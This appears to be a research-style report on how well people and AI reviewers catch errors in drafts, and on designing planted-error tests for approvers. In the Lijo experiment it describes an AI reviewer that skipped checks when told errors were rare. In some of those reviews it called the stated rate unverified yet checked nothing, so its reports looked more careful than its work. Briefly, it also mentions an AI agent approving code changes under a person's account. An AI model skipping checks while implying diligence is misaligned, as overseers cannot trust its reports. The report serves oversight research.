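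Management consultants also did worse with AI on a task that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also had an introduction to prompting. On average, the consultants without AI took 38 minutes, those with GPT-4 took 31, and those who also had the introduction took 26. Nobody planted errors in this experiment, so it measures the quality of the final answers but not how many of GPT-4's mistakes the consultants noticed.

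### Whether AI authorship makes errors harder to catch

People might miss errors in AI drafts because a machine wrote them, or because people miss many errors in any draft. To separate these explanations, a trial needs a second group that reads the same errors in drafts they believe a colleague wrote. None of these trials had one:

| Trial | Comparison group or condition | What the comparison measures |
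|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing AI-drafted replies | None | Nothing beyond the detection rate itself |
| Radiologists with suggested ratings | The same radiologists with correct suggestions | The effect of a wrong suggestion |
| Physicians with AI training | Physicians with error-free AI advice | The effect of errors in the advice |
| 223 health professionals | Performance without AI | The effect of wrong AI advice compared with none |
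| Management consultants | Consultants without AI | The effect of having GPT-4 for an unsuitable task |

The physicians' detection rate of one-third is similar to that of peer reviewers reading papers written by people. The comparison gives no reason to assume that AI authorship has a large effect on detection, but it doesn't rule out an effect, since the tasks and errors were different.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of patients' records and identified 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. The errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, so the detection rates could differ greatly despite the similar counts.

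People can catch many more errors in a text when finding them is their whole task. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. GPT-4 caught 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds.

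Human review can also work well on machine-written text. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are probably easier to spot than a plausible mistake by a newer AI system.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers catch

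An approver may rely on an AI reviewer's report instead of reading a document closely. Suppose 10 of 100 memos contain a serious error and the AI reviewer raises no false alarms. If it catches 7 of the 10, about 3% of the memos it passes still contain one. If it catches only 2, about 8% do. So the approver needs to know how often the system catches the kinds of error these memos contain.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In Litvak's test with 100 errors in psychology papers, the worst of the 11 systems caught 30 and the best caught 71 (95% interval about 61% to 79%). More expensive systems weren't always better. The best system cost 30 cents per paper, while a commercial tool that cost about $50 per paper caught 57 errors.

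The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues gives a more detailed picture. Twelve systems reviewed astrophysics and machine-learning papers containing 357 planted errors. The table shows average detection rates, leaving out two small systems that found almost nothing:

| Error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
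| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The systems caught only about a quarter of the blatant citation errors in the astrophysics papers, even though these errors reversed the cited study's conclusion. Blatant errors were usually easier to catch than subtle ones. General errors were an exception because the subtle ones were mostly typing mistakes, which are harmless but easy to see, while the blatant ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

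Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best overall. The researchers built Skepthical themselves from several AI models and tools that run calculations and retrieve cited papers. It caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 caught 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

Detection rates varied widely by model. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

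More detailed instructions had about as large an effect. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request and 61% with detailed instructions. A prompt of fewer than 500 words that listed four kinds of problem, with a short example of each, produced most of that improvement. Human code reviewers improved similarly when researchers asked them to consider security.

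AI reviewers can miss most planted errors even when told explicitly what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and tested two older models that anyone can download. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the results and figures. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends under the ordinary request.

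The word "reviewed" on an AI system's report is almost meaningless unless the approver knows which model wrote it and what its instructions were. Even then, an old test may not apply. In late 2025, the best of five models in *FLAWS* located 39.1% of the planted errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. Newer systems have scored much higher on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks use different errors and scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from better models.

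Zubeldia and colleagues also examined whether a blatant error distracts an AI reviewer from other errors in the same paper. The systems caught 50% of errors when the worst of the other three errors was clear and 45% when it was blatant, a difference that could easily be chance. Every altered copy contained several errors, so the benchmark can't show whether AI reviewers behave differently when a document contains only one.

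### Missing material and unopened sources

AI reviewers, like people, have difficulty noticing omissions. In one of Litvak's papers, the missing passage was the researchers' confirmation that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader couldn't rule out that they had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. None of the AI systems asked about this, although Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have.

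*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find an omission in an AI-drafted legal document is to do the research again. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but nothing in the draft points to an important court decision that the AI system overlooked.

That is too strong as a general rule, because a director who opens the library's lease can see what the budget memo left out. But the argument is convincing for an overlooked court decision, since a reviewer who reads only the draft could miss the decision every time, even if they read every word.

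AI reviewers may also fail to open a source that is available to them. Claude Code could download the papers cited in the astrophysics manuscripts, but Zubeldia and colleagues found that it never did. It caught 27% of the citation errors, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, which had to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47%. Many of the errors it missed were in claims it had never selected for checking.

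Retrieval made no clear difference in machine learning, where several systems without it caught nearly 60% of the citation errors. The models' training data probably covered that literature well enough for them to detect many false claims without retrieval. An organisation's own contracts and letters are unlikely to be in a model's training data, so the astrophysics result is the better guide for office documents.

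An AI reviewer's description of a source doesn't prove that it used the source. When Alharbi gave the models only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures the models had not received. When the models were given the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores.

### False alarms from AI reviewers

Zubeldia and colleagues defined the false-alarm rate as the share of a system's objections to clean papers that were clearly wrong. Overall rates were mostly low but varied widely by subject. Among the leading systems, false alarms made up 30% of objections about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

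The short list of problems that helped systems catch more errors also led to more false alarms in astrophysics. With the list, between 17% and 27% of their objections were wrong, compared with between 1% and 9% with the one-sentence request.

False alarms were a bigger problem in a test of AI systems that check legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of objections that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about 41% of its objections were correct.

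A lawyer using that checker would find six false alarms for every four real errors. The checker may still be worth using, since a fabricated citation can lead to court sanctions and most citations are quick to look up. The same ratio would be less acceptable for objections that each take an hour to investigate.

### Adding a second model

Running the same model again may reveal few additional errors. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and found no new ones. Pooling results from different models raised the total from 71 errors to 91, and adding two commercial tools raised it to 93.

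However, someone has to read all the objections. The 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, or about 360 per paper, including duplicates. An approver would need another way to sort them, and a second AI system used for sorting could discard comments that identify real errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of adding a second model as a reviewer, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 errors (57%), while two Opus reviews caught 64 (43%).

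The mixed pair's gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. GPT-5.4 caught 64 errors by itself, while the Opus review in the mixed pair caught 56. On the 29 documents that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scoring also makes the advantage of the mixed pair uncertain. A program compared words in each review with a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Opus caught.

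The two models tended to miss the same errors. One caught 56 of the 150 errors and the other caught 64, with 35 in common. If their results had been independent, the overlap would have been about 24. The capture-recapture formula for two reviewers would therefore estimate 56 × 64/35, or about 102 errors, instead of 150. Using different AI models evidently isn't enough to make that estimate reliable.

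Systems that work in different ways may complement each other better. In the astrophysics benchmark, Skepthical was best at citation errors because it retrieved the papers, while Claude Code was best at numerical errors because it wrote programs to check the figures. For both kinds of error, whether one system caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If their results were independent, together they would catch about 61% of the citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone.

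### How much checking pays

More checking catches more errors but takes more time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo uses a simple model to find the point where another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile.

Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and suppose no draft contains more than one. A reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an error that is there with probability

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

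where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. The first few minutes find the most, and each later minute adds less.

Fixing an error takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later, for example because staff have to correct figures that a client has already used. The total expected time per draft is

V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ). In the next minute, the reviewer has roughly a 1 in κ chance of finding such an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking therefore pays until the chance of an undiscovered error falls to

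q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is already below q†, checking doesn't pay at all. Otherwise, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, it takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to fix it and 600 minutes to deal with one that escapes. The threshold q† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%, which gives these results:

| Drafts containing an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
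|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better drafting system lets the reviewer stop checking sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong drafts that go out until checking is no longer worthwhile.

A low detection rate can result from a sensible decision to limit the time spent checking. If 1% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who catches 15% of errors may be checking as much as is worthwhile. Before concluding that the reviewer was careless, a researcher should ask how reliable the drafts normally are and how much harm a missed error would do.

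Trusting the drafts too much loses more time than it saves. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of the reviewer's time per draft, but the total time per draft, including time lost to escaped errors, rises by 33.5 minutes.

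A reviewer who thinks errors are m times rarer than they are adds κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes to the total, provided the reviewer still does some checking. In the example, overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so trusting the drafts too little is safer than trusting them too much.

The formulas depend on this particular curve for finding errors. Lijo shows that under any other curve, trusting the drafts too much still never makes a reviewer check for longer or let fewer errors through. The model also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the harm an escaped error does. In many offices that harm falls on somebody else, so the reviewer has a reason to check less than the organisation would want.

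Making drafts easier to check lowers κ, which should reduce the share of errors that escape. An AI system could do this by linking each figure to its source. The prediction fits evidence in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI output more when it is harder to verify. According to the same review, AI-written explanations don't reliably reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, so a link to the source is probably safer than an explanation.

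### An AI reviewer that trusted the drafts

Lijo tested the model in October 2026 with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. A smaller Claude model used official filings to draft briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and the reviewer checked them. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits.

Under the reviewer's instructions, looking up one line of a company's accounts counted as 3 minutes, and letting a wrong figure reach the client counted as 600. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

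Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 drafts with errors at each setting. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped the most, which matches the model's assumption.

Next, Lijo let the reviewer decide how much to check and told it the true share of wrong drafts. When the share was 2%, the reviewer made no lookups in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more, it checked every line in all of them. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking.

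The most important test used 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error. When the instructions correctly gave the error rate as 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The detection rate fell from 100% to 25% with the same drafts, model and tools.

Based on the times given in the instructions, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. An organisation that tells its AI reviewer how reliable the drafts are therefore needs to be accurate. In a separate test, when the instructions gave no error rate, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts.

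Warning the reviewer barely helped. Lijo repeated the test with the false 3% rate and told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. It missed 7 of the 12 errors. An approver who read only those reports could easily mistake the cautious wording for a careful check.

The reviewer missed errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have revealed them. Across the two versions of the test with the false rate and the one with the true rate, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up such a line, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where it didn't. Counting lookups would therefore have been a good way to identify the unreliable reviews in this experiment.

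The experiment didn't test people. The AI reviewer had the costs of checking in its instructions and usually did the arithmetic, but a human approver may have only a vague idea of those costs and may rely more on past experience than on a stated error rate. The results resemble those of the trial in which consultants worked faster and less accurately with GPT-4, but that trial didn't measure how much they trusted it.

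Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, the model's true error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the prices in the instructions, a full check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4.5%, so the reviewer could have skipped it.

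## Past tests of whether approvers read what they approve

Some people have tested whether approvers read at all by planting items so absurd that any reader should object. In the best-known cases, US government investigators tested an energy-labeling program and research ethics boards, two researchers tested people signing up for a social network, and a Texas legislator tested his colleagues. Approvers let the absurd item through every time, although some had probably read it.

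### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy ran it jointly. In 2009 and 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the two agencies approved 15 of them, rejected 2 and had not responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

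The 15 approvals, three-quarters of the applications, mainly show that the agencies rarely checked whether manufacturers were telling the truth. Most of the products were ordinary ones, such as a refrigerator and a dishwasher, with invented figures that met the programme's requirements. An official could have read every word of those forms and still approved them.

The alarm clock is a much better test of reading. The investigators submitted a petrol-powered clock radio called "Black Gold", described as about the size of a small generator and "surprisingly quiet", and the EPA approved it. The online system sent applications for human review only when the figures looked unusual. The clock's efficiency figures were plausible, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description.

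Officials read the application for another absurd product, a room air cleaner, closely enough to question it, but approved it without checking the answer. The fake company's website illustrated the air cleaner with a photograph of a space heater that had a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Officials noticed that the form lacked a file number for a safety standard and asked about it, then accepted an emailed assurance that the product met the standard. They also questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any approved model, and again accepted an email confirming the figure without checking it.

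The two rejections came from outside checks. An official asked the institute that had supposedly tested a ventilating fan and learned that it had not. A light bulb was rejected because it needed certification from a designated laboratory.

The agencies told GAO they were moving towards independent testing before approval for most kinds of product. By 2011, according to GAO, manufacturers were complaining about the cost of this testing, and some were considering participating less in the programme. Independent testing would have stopped the alarm clock even if officials still didn't read the descriptions, because there was no clock to test.

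GAO also found an error it hadn't planted. Some of the agencies' own forms warned applicants that false statements were a crime under Title 19 of the US Code, but the law is in Title 18.

### The fake medical study

In the United States, an ethics board, called an institutional review board, must approve a trial of a drug or medical device on people before it starts. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators made up a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several official examples of high-risk devices. The investigators used information from the internet to write a vague trial plan, forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and sent everything to three independent boards.

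One board approved the trial unanimously after minor changes. The other two asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other the diagram the surgeon would use to record incisions. When GAO contacted them afterwards, an employee of one board called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen at that board.

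The board that approved the plan had probably read at least some of it, and its main failure may have been to believe what it read. The full board discussed the plan and asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as evidence that no further risk assessment was needed. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

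The two boards that objected are a very small comparison group, but their objections show that people doing the same job could see serious problems in the same documents. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. A forgery that looks genuine is therefore a poor way to test whether reviewers read the documents, however serious the forgery is.

The investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the Department of Health and Human Services. Their fake device company then applied for an "assurance", the department's recognition that an organisation has promised to follow the rules on human research, and named the fake board in its application. The department approved it. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and Kutz reports that the department didn't check whether the information was true. The company put its assurance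 number on its website, and representatives of one of the boards that rejected the trial said the number had made the company seem credible.

Outsiders approached the fake organizations in both GAO investigations. Real companies tried to buy products from two of the fake manufacturers, and a medical research company asked the fake ethics board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. GAO turned the request down and destroyed the papers. A researcher who invents a supplier or a colleague for a live test should plan for similar enquiries.

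ProPublica identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB in Colorado. Coast said it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials protected the system, and that it was reforming its reviews. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still called for better federal oversight and for an examination of how effective the boards were.

### The first-born clause

The kidney experiment with older adults followed up an earlier one with students. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students thought they were helping their university evaluate a real one. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child and allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and employers.

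Ninety-three percent of the students accepted the terms. When asked about their concerns, only nine mentioned the child clause, and 11 mentioned data sharing, according to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox*. The terms should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but 86% of the students spent less than a minute on them, and the median was 14 seconds.

These times are stronger evidence than the acceptances, because people can read an absurd clause and accept it anyway. Sovern notes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that, in an early version of the paper, all nine students who objected to the clause still signed up. They may have assumed that nobody could enforce it.

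Refusing the terms is weak evidence of reading, too. In the published results, about 38 students (7%) refused, but only nine students mentioned the child clause, so most of those who refused gave no sign of having seen it. Students who refused spent an average of 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted, but in the experiment with older adults, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found no significant difference in reading time. Neither experiment gave anyone a clean copy of the terms, which would have shown how many people refuse ordinary ones.

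The older adults also said they spent 12 to 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks when they joined, but in the experiment they spent an average of 81 seconds. Although the services were different, the gap is so large that an organisation shouldn't rely on approvers' own estimates of how long they read.

Obar (2016) presented the student results to Canada's privacy commissioner in a submission also called *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*. He argued that making policies shorter or simpler wouldn't be enough, because people see policies as an obstacle to what they came to do. He suggested support services like those that help people file their taxes.

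### The Texas resolution

On April Fool's Day 1971, the Texas House of Representatives passed a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo for "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". DeSalvo had confessed to being the Boston Strangler, who was thought to have killed 13 women. He never stood trial for the murders, but was serving a life sentence for other crimes.

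Time's *The Nation* reported that nobody voted against the resolution. Tom Moore Jr., a representative from Waco, had introduced it to show how carelessly legislators voted on obscure measures. Museum of Hoaxes' *The April Fool Archive* names a second sponsor, Lane Denton. After the vote, Moore withdrew the resolution and explained the joke.

This test provides the weakest evidence about reading. The resolution gave DeSalvo's name but not his crimes, so a legislator who read every word and didn't recognise the name might have found it odd but harmless. The lack of dissenting votes also doesn't show how many members were paying attention, or whether any of them saw the joke and played along.

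Legislators also had reasons not to look closely. Snopes points out that they see a steady stream of honorary resolutions with no legal effect, and usually approve a colleague's as a courtesy, expecting the same in return. If nearly all of these resolutions are harmless, reading each one carefully may be a poor use of time. Someone approving a contract has much less reason to skip reading it.

### Duty, substitutes and placement

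The cases differ in ways that affect what each can show:

| Planted item | Duty to read | What replaced reading or checking | Where the item was | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | The EPA was responsible for the label, but its procedure didn't require a person to read every description | Software that looked for unusual figures | In the product description, outside the figures | None |
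| Medical study | Yes, the board had to judge the risks before approving | Trust in a false claim of FDA clearance | Throughout the plan | Two other boards, both of which objected |
| First-born clause | None beyond what clicking "agree" implies | Nothing | Among thousands of words of standard terms | None |
| DeSalvo resolution | Part of the job in principle, though custom was to approve | Trust in the sponsor | In the main text, in euphemisms | None |

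As far as GAO's account shows, the procedure didn't require any official to read about the alarm clock, so the fault was in the procedure rather than in any individual. The same could be true of the code changes at Bashi AI that an AI agent approved through Manji's account. If someone had planted an absurd comment in one of those changes, the test would have measured the agent's reading, even though the record named Manji. A tester therefore needs to find out who or what handles a document before deciding whose reading the test measures.

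Where the item is placed matters just as much. Suppose the library's director reads the two-page budget memo carefully but skips a 40-page appendix. Missing an absurd sentence on page 30 of the appendix would show only that the director didn't read that page. That is a serious finding if the director is supposed to check the appendix, but it doesn't show whether the director read the memo. For a test of basic reading, the item belongs in a part that the approver is clearly expected to read and that no summary or automated check can replace.

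### What a single deception proves

The alarm clock shows that a product could get the Energy Star label without anyone reading its description. One such case disproves an organisation's claim that a person reads every application before approving it. It may also justify changing the procedure, particularly if a mistake could hurt someone.

A single test doesn't show how often approvers let absurd sentences through. If a tester plants one in a randomly chosen document and the document is approved, the share that approvers let through could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The same range applies to a reviewer who was given one planted error and missed it.

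Even the lower limit of 5% holds only if the tester tried once. Someone who tries 20 pranks on approvers who catch 95% of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. Failed pranks also make poor news stories, so the famous ones are a biased sample. GAO largely avoided this problem by reporting the rejected and unanswered applications along with the approvals.

However, GAO's investigators chose three ethics boards with relatively light initial paperwork rather than a random sample, which may have made approval more likely. They also changed the Energy Star test as it went along. One investigator says in Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they moved on to odder products after common ones had passed without real scrutiny. This was a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the share of approvals a poor estimate of how the programme treated ordinary applications.

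Even if GAO had chosen the three boards at random, one approval would be very weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the approval rate would run from 6% to 79%. In The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the biochemist Adil Shamoo says the country has about 10,000 boards, and that if 10% of them are bad, a million people are at risk. The 10% is a supposition, and GAO's result is also compatible with a figure several times higher.

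The terms-of-service experiment had enough participants to estimate a rate. Nine of 543 students mentioned the child clause, which gives a 95% interval of 0.9% to 3.1%. But this estimate covers only one clause in one document, and the students might read an employment contract quite differently. To estimate how much an approver reads at work, a researcher would have to test a large random sample of that approver's own documents.

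The two boards that objected to the medical study clearly examined it, but each was tested only once, and a single catch is no better than a single miss for estimating how often a board catches such plans. By the same calculation, each board's true catch rate could be as low as 5%.

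## Designing a test for people who approve AI-drafted work

Suppose AI systems draft the documents that three people sign. An executive approves budgets and contracts, a government official decides permit applications, and a legislator introduces bills. Someone wants to know whether they read the drafts.

Few people who approve AI-drafted work check it alone. An assistant may read a contract first, a lawyer may check a bill, and an AI system may compare figures with their sources. A test can measure either what the approver catches or what the whole office catches, so the researcher has to choose between them before planting errors.

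To test the whole office's review process, the researcher plants the error in the AI draft before anyone sees it and counts it as caught no matter who finds it. This suits a company that wants to know whether a wrong contract would go out and cares less about who stops it. To test only the person who gives final approval, the researcher plants the error in the copy that goes to that person, after the staff and AI checkers have finished. This suits decisions where the law or the public relies on the approver's own judgement.

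An office's detection rate can be very different from the executive's own. If staff and AI checkers catch 80% of errors and the executive catches 10% of the rest, the office's detection rate is 82%, and the executive has contributed only 2 percentage points of that.

### Telling unread documents from missed errors

One missed error can't show whether an approver read the document. A detection rate can give some idea, provided the researcher knows how often readers catch the same errors. The formula below is an original derivation from elementary probability, not a published method:

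L = r × d

The share of documents that approvers read equals their detection rate in live work divided by the detection rate among people who read the documents, which is measured in a calibration group. If the calibration group catches 90% of gross errors, such as a contract price ten times too high, and the approvers catch 36%, then the approvers read 0.36/0.90, or 40%, of the documents.

Researchers should measure d instead of guessing it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If approvers read every document and caught 44% of the errors, a researcher who assumed that readers catch 90% would conclude that the approvers had read only about half the documents.

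The formula is also accurate only if approvers who read a document do as well as the calibration group. They will probably do worse in live work, as the radiologists in the breast X-ray study did. The formula would give an r of 80% (0.70/0.88) for those radiologists, although they presumably looked at every X-ray. If approvers who read a document catch only 70% of gross errors in live work, the true r in the contract example is 51%, not 40%.

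Approvers may also notice an error and say nothing. The experts in *EduPanel* gave planted errors noticeably lower agreement scores than correct assessments, but they revised their own ratings about as often for planted errors (21% of the time) as for correct assessments (17%). The results don't distinguish an approver who has doubts but signs anyway from one who never opened the document.

These problems make r too low, but help from other people or tools makes it too high, because the formula assumes that nobody catches an error in a document they haven't read. If an AI checker catches 60% of gross errors and the approver passes on its findings without reading any of the documents, the formula gives an r of 67%.

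### Adding harder errors to detect skimming

An approver who skims a contract may notice a price that is ten times too high but not a clause that contradicts an attachment. Planting some harder errors can therefore help distinguish skimming from careful reading. The researcher needs a second calibration group, which gets only a minute or two per document.

Suppose careful readers catch 90% of gross errors and 50% of hard ones, while skimmers catch 60% and 10%. All three of these groups of approvers would catch 36% of the gross errors:

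| Documents read carefully | Skimmed | Not read | Gross errors caught | Hard errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 36% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 36% | 6% |

Only hard errors can distinguish approvers who skim from those who never do, and the test needs many of them. If approvers caught 13 of 100 hard errors, the 95% interval would be 8% to 21%, even if the results were independent. That range barely includes the 20% expected from approvers who never skim.

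### A year in one office

Before testing anyone, the researcher should check whether the approvers have time to read. Naito compares the reading time available with the number of documents multiplied by the time each one needs. For example, an approver who signs 40 documents a month, each needing 15 minutes to read properly, needs 10 hours. If the approver has only four hours, at most 40% of the documents can get a proper reading, and a test that finds an r of 40% has measured the time available for reading.

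In a study that Naito cites, patent examiners had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

If the workload is reasonable, a year's test of an office with 12 such approvers might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Amount | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Documents signed | 5,760 | None |
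| Gross errors | 96, or 8 per approver | 48 hours to write and check |
| Hard errors | 48, or 4 per approver | 24 hours to write and check |
| Clean controls | 144 ordinary documents, left unaltered | None for approvers |
| Calibration group | 20 people read 15 documents each, of which 3 contain a gross error and 2 a hard one | 75 hours |
| Scoring | 288 documents, with two scorers spending 5 minutes each | 48 hours |
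| Restoring the clean text and getting a new signature | 144 documents | 24 hours for a clerk, 12 for approvers |

Each altered document contains one error, so 2.5% of the documents are altered. The whole test takes 231 hours, about 16% of the time the approvers would need to read everything they sign. The approvers account for only 12 of those hours, one each. Adding a separate group of skimmers would take perhaps 10 more hours.

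In the calibration group, a third of the documents contain an error, compared with 2.5% in live work. Matching the live rate would mean giving each person 200 documents, or 50 hours of reading. Few offices could spare that much time, so the researcher should report r as a probable underestimate.

Suppose the approvers catch 35 of the 96 gross errors, or 36%. If results from the same approver have a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval, adjusted for the small number of approvers, runs from 22% to 54%. If the calibration group catches 90%, dividing by that rate gives an estimated share of documents read of about 40%, with a range of 24% to 60%. The true range is slightly wider because the 90% is also an estimate.

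That is precise enough to show that many documents go unread, but not how carefully approvers read the others, because 48 hard errors are too few to reliably separate the three groups in the skimming table. Only an extreme result, such as approvers catching none of the hard errors, would show this in the first year.

An r of 40% could mean that everyone reads 40% of their documents, or that five of the 12 approvers read everything and the other seven read nothing. The individual scores should show which. If everyone reads 40%, each approver would catch about three of their eight gross errors, whereas if only five read, those five would catch about seven errors each and the others would catch none.

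### Why few signers can be judged singly

An approver who catches three of eight gross errors has a 95% interval of 14% to 69%. Planting more errors would narrow it, but if more than about 5% of the documents are altered, approvers will probably notice. This limits how much anyone can learn about one person in a year:

| Approver | Documents signed in a year | Most errors the researcher can plant |
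|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| Executive | 480 | 24 |
| Official deciding applications | 2,000 | 100 |

The airport data suggest that even a rough comparison between screeners needs about 93 to 189 results. Of these three approvers, only the official signs enough to reach that range, and 100 results would still be too few to justify a penalty based on the exact score.

A run of misses on gross errors is more informative. An approver who catches none of eight probably has a true detection rate below 31%. If people catch 90% of gross errors in the documents they read, that approver probably reads at most about a third of the documents. The result doesn't prove that the approver reads nothing. Someone who reads 40% of their documents has about a 3% chance of missing all eight errors, and in an office of 12 such people, the chance that at least one of them misses all eight is 29%.

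### Documents with legal effect

If a company executive signs a memo with a wrong figure, a clerk can replace the memo before anyone acts on it. But signing a permit or regulation may itself create rights, start the time limit for an appeal or make something a crime, and reversing it may take another legal act. The usual rules about consent and removing errors are therefore not enough, and nobody should plant an error in a text that could take effect.

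One alternative is to plant the errors in a pre-approval copy. The official receives this copy at the stage when people normally comment on a draft and says whether it is ready to sign. The test then ends, and the clerk restores the clean text before anyone signs. The test copy should have its own document number, which the signing system rejects.

Officials may read a pre-approval copy less carefully because they expect to see the document again. The calibration group should get the same instructions, and the researcher should report the result as the detection rate at that stage, not at signature.

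A parallel docket, which is a set of invented cases mixed in with the real ones in the official's queue, avoids this problem. The case system holds back every decision on the invented cases, so no letter, payment or permit goes out. Someone also has to check that the invented applicants don't share a name and address with a real person.

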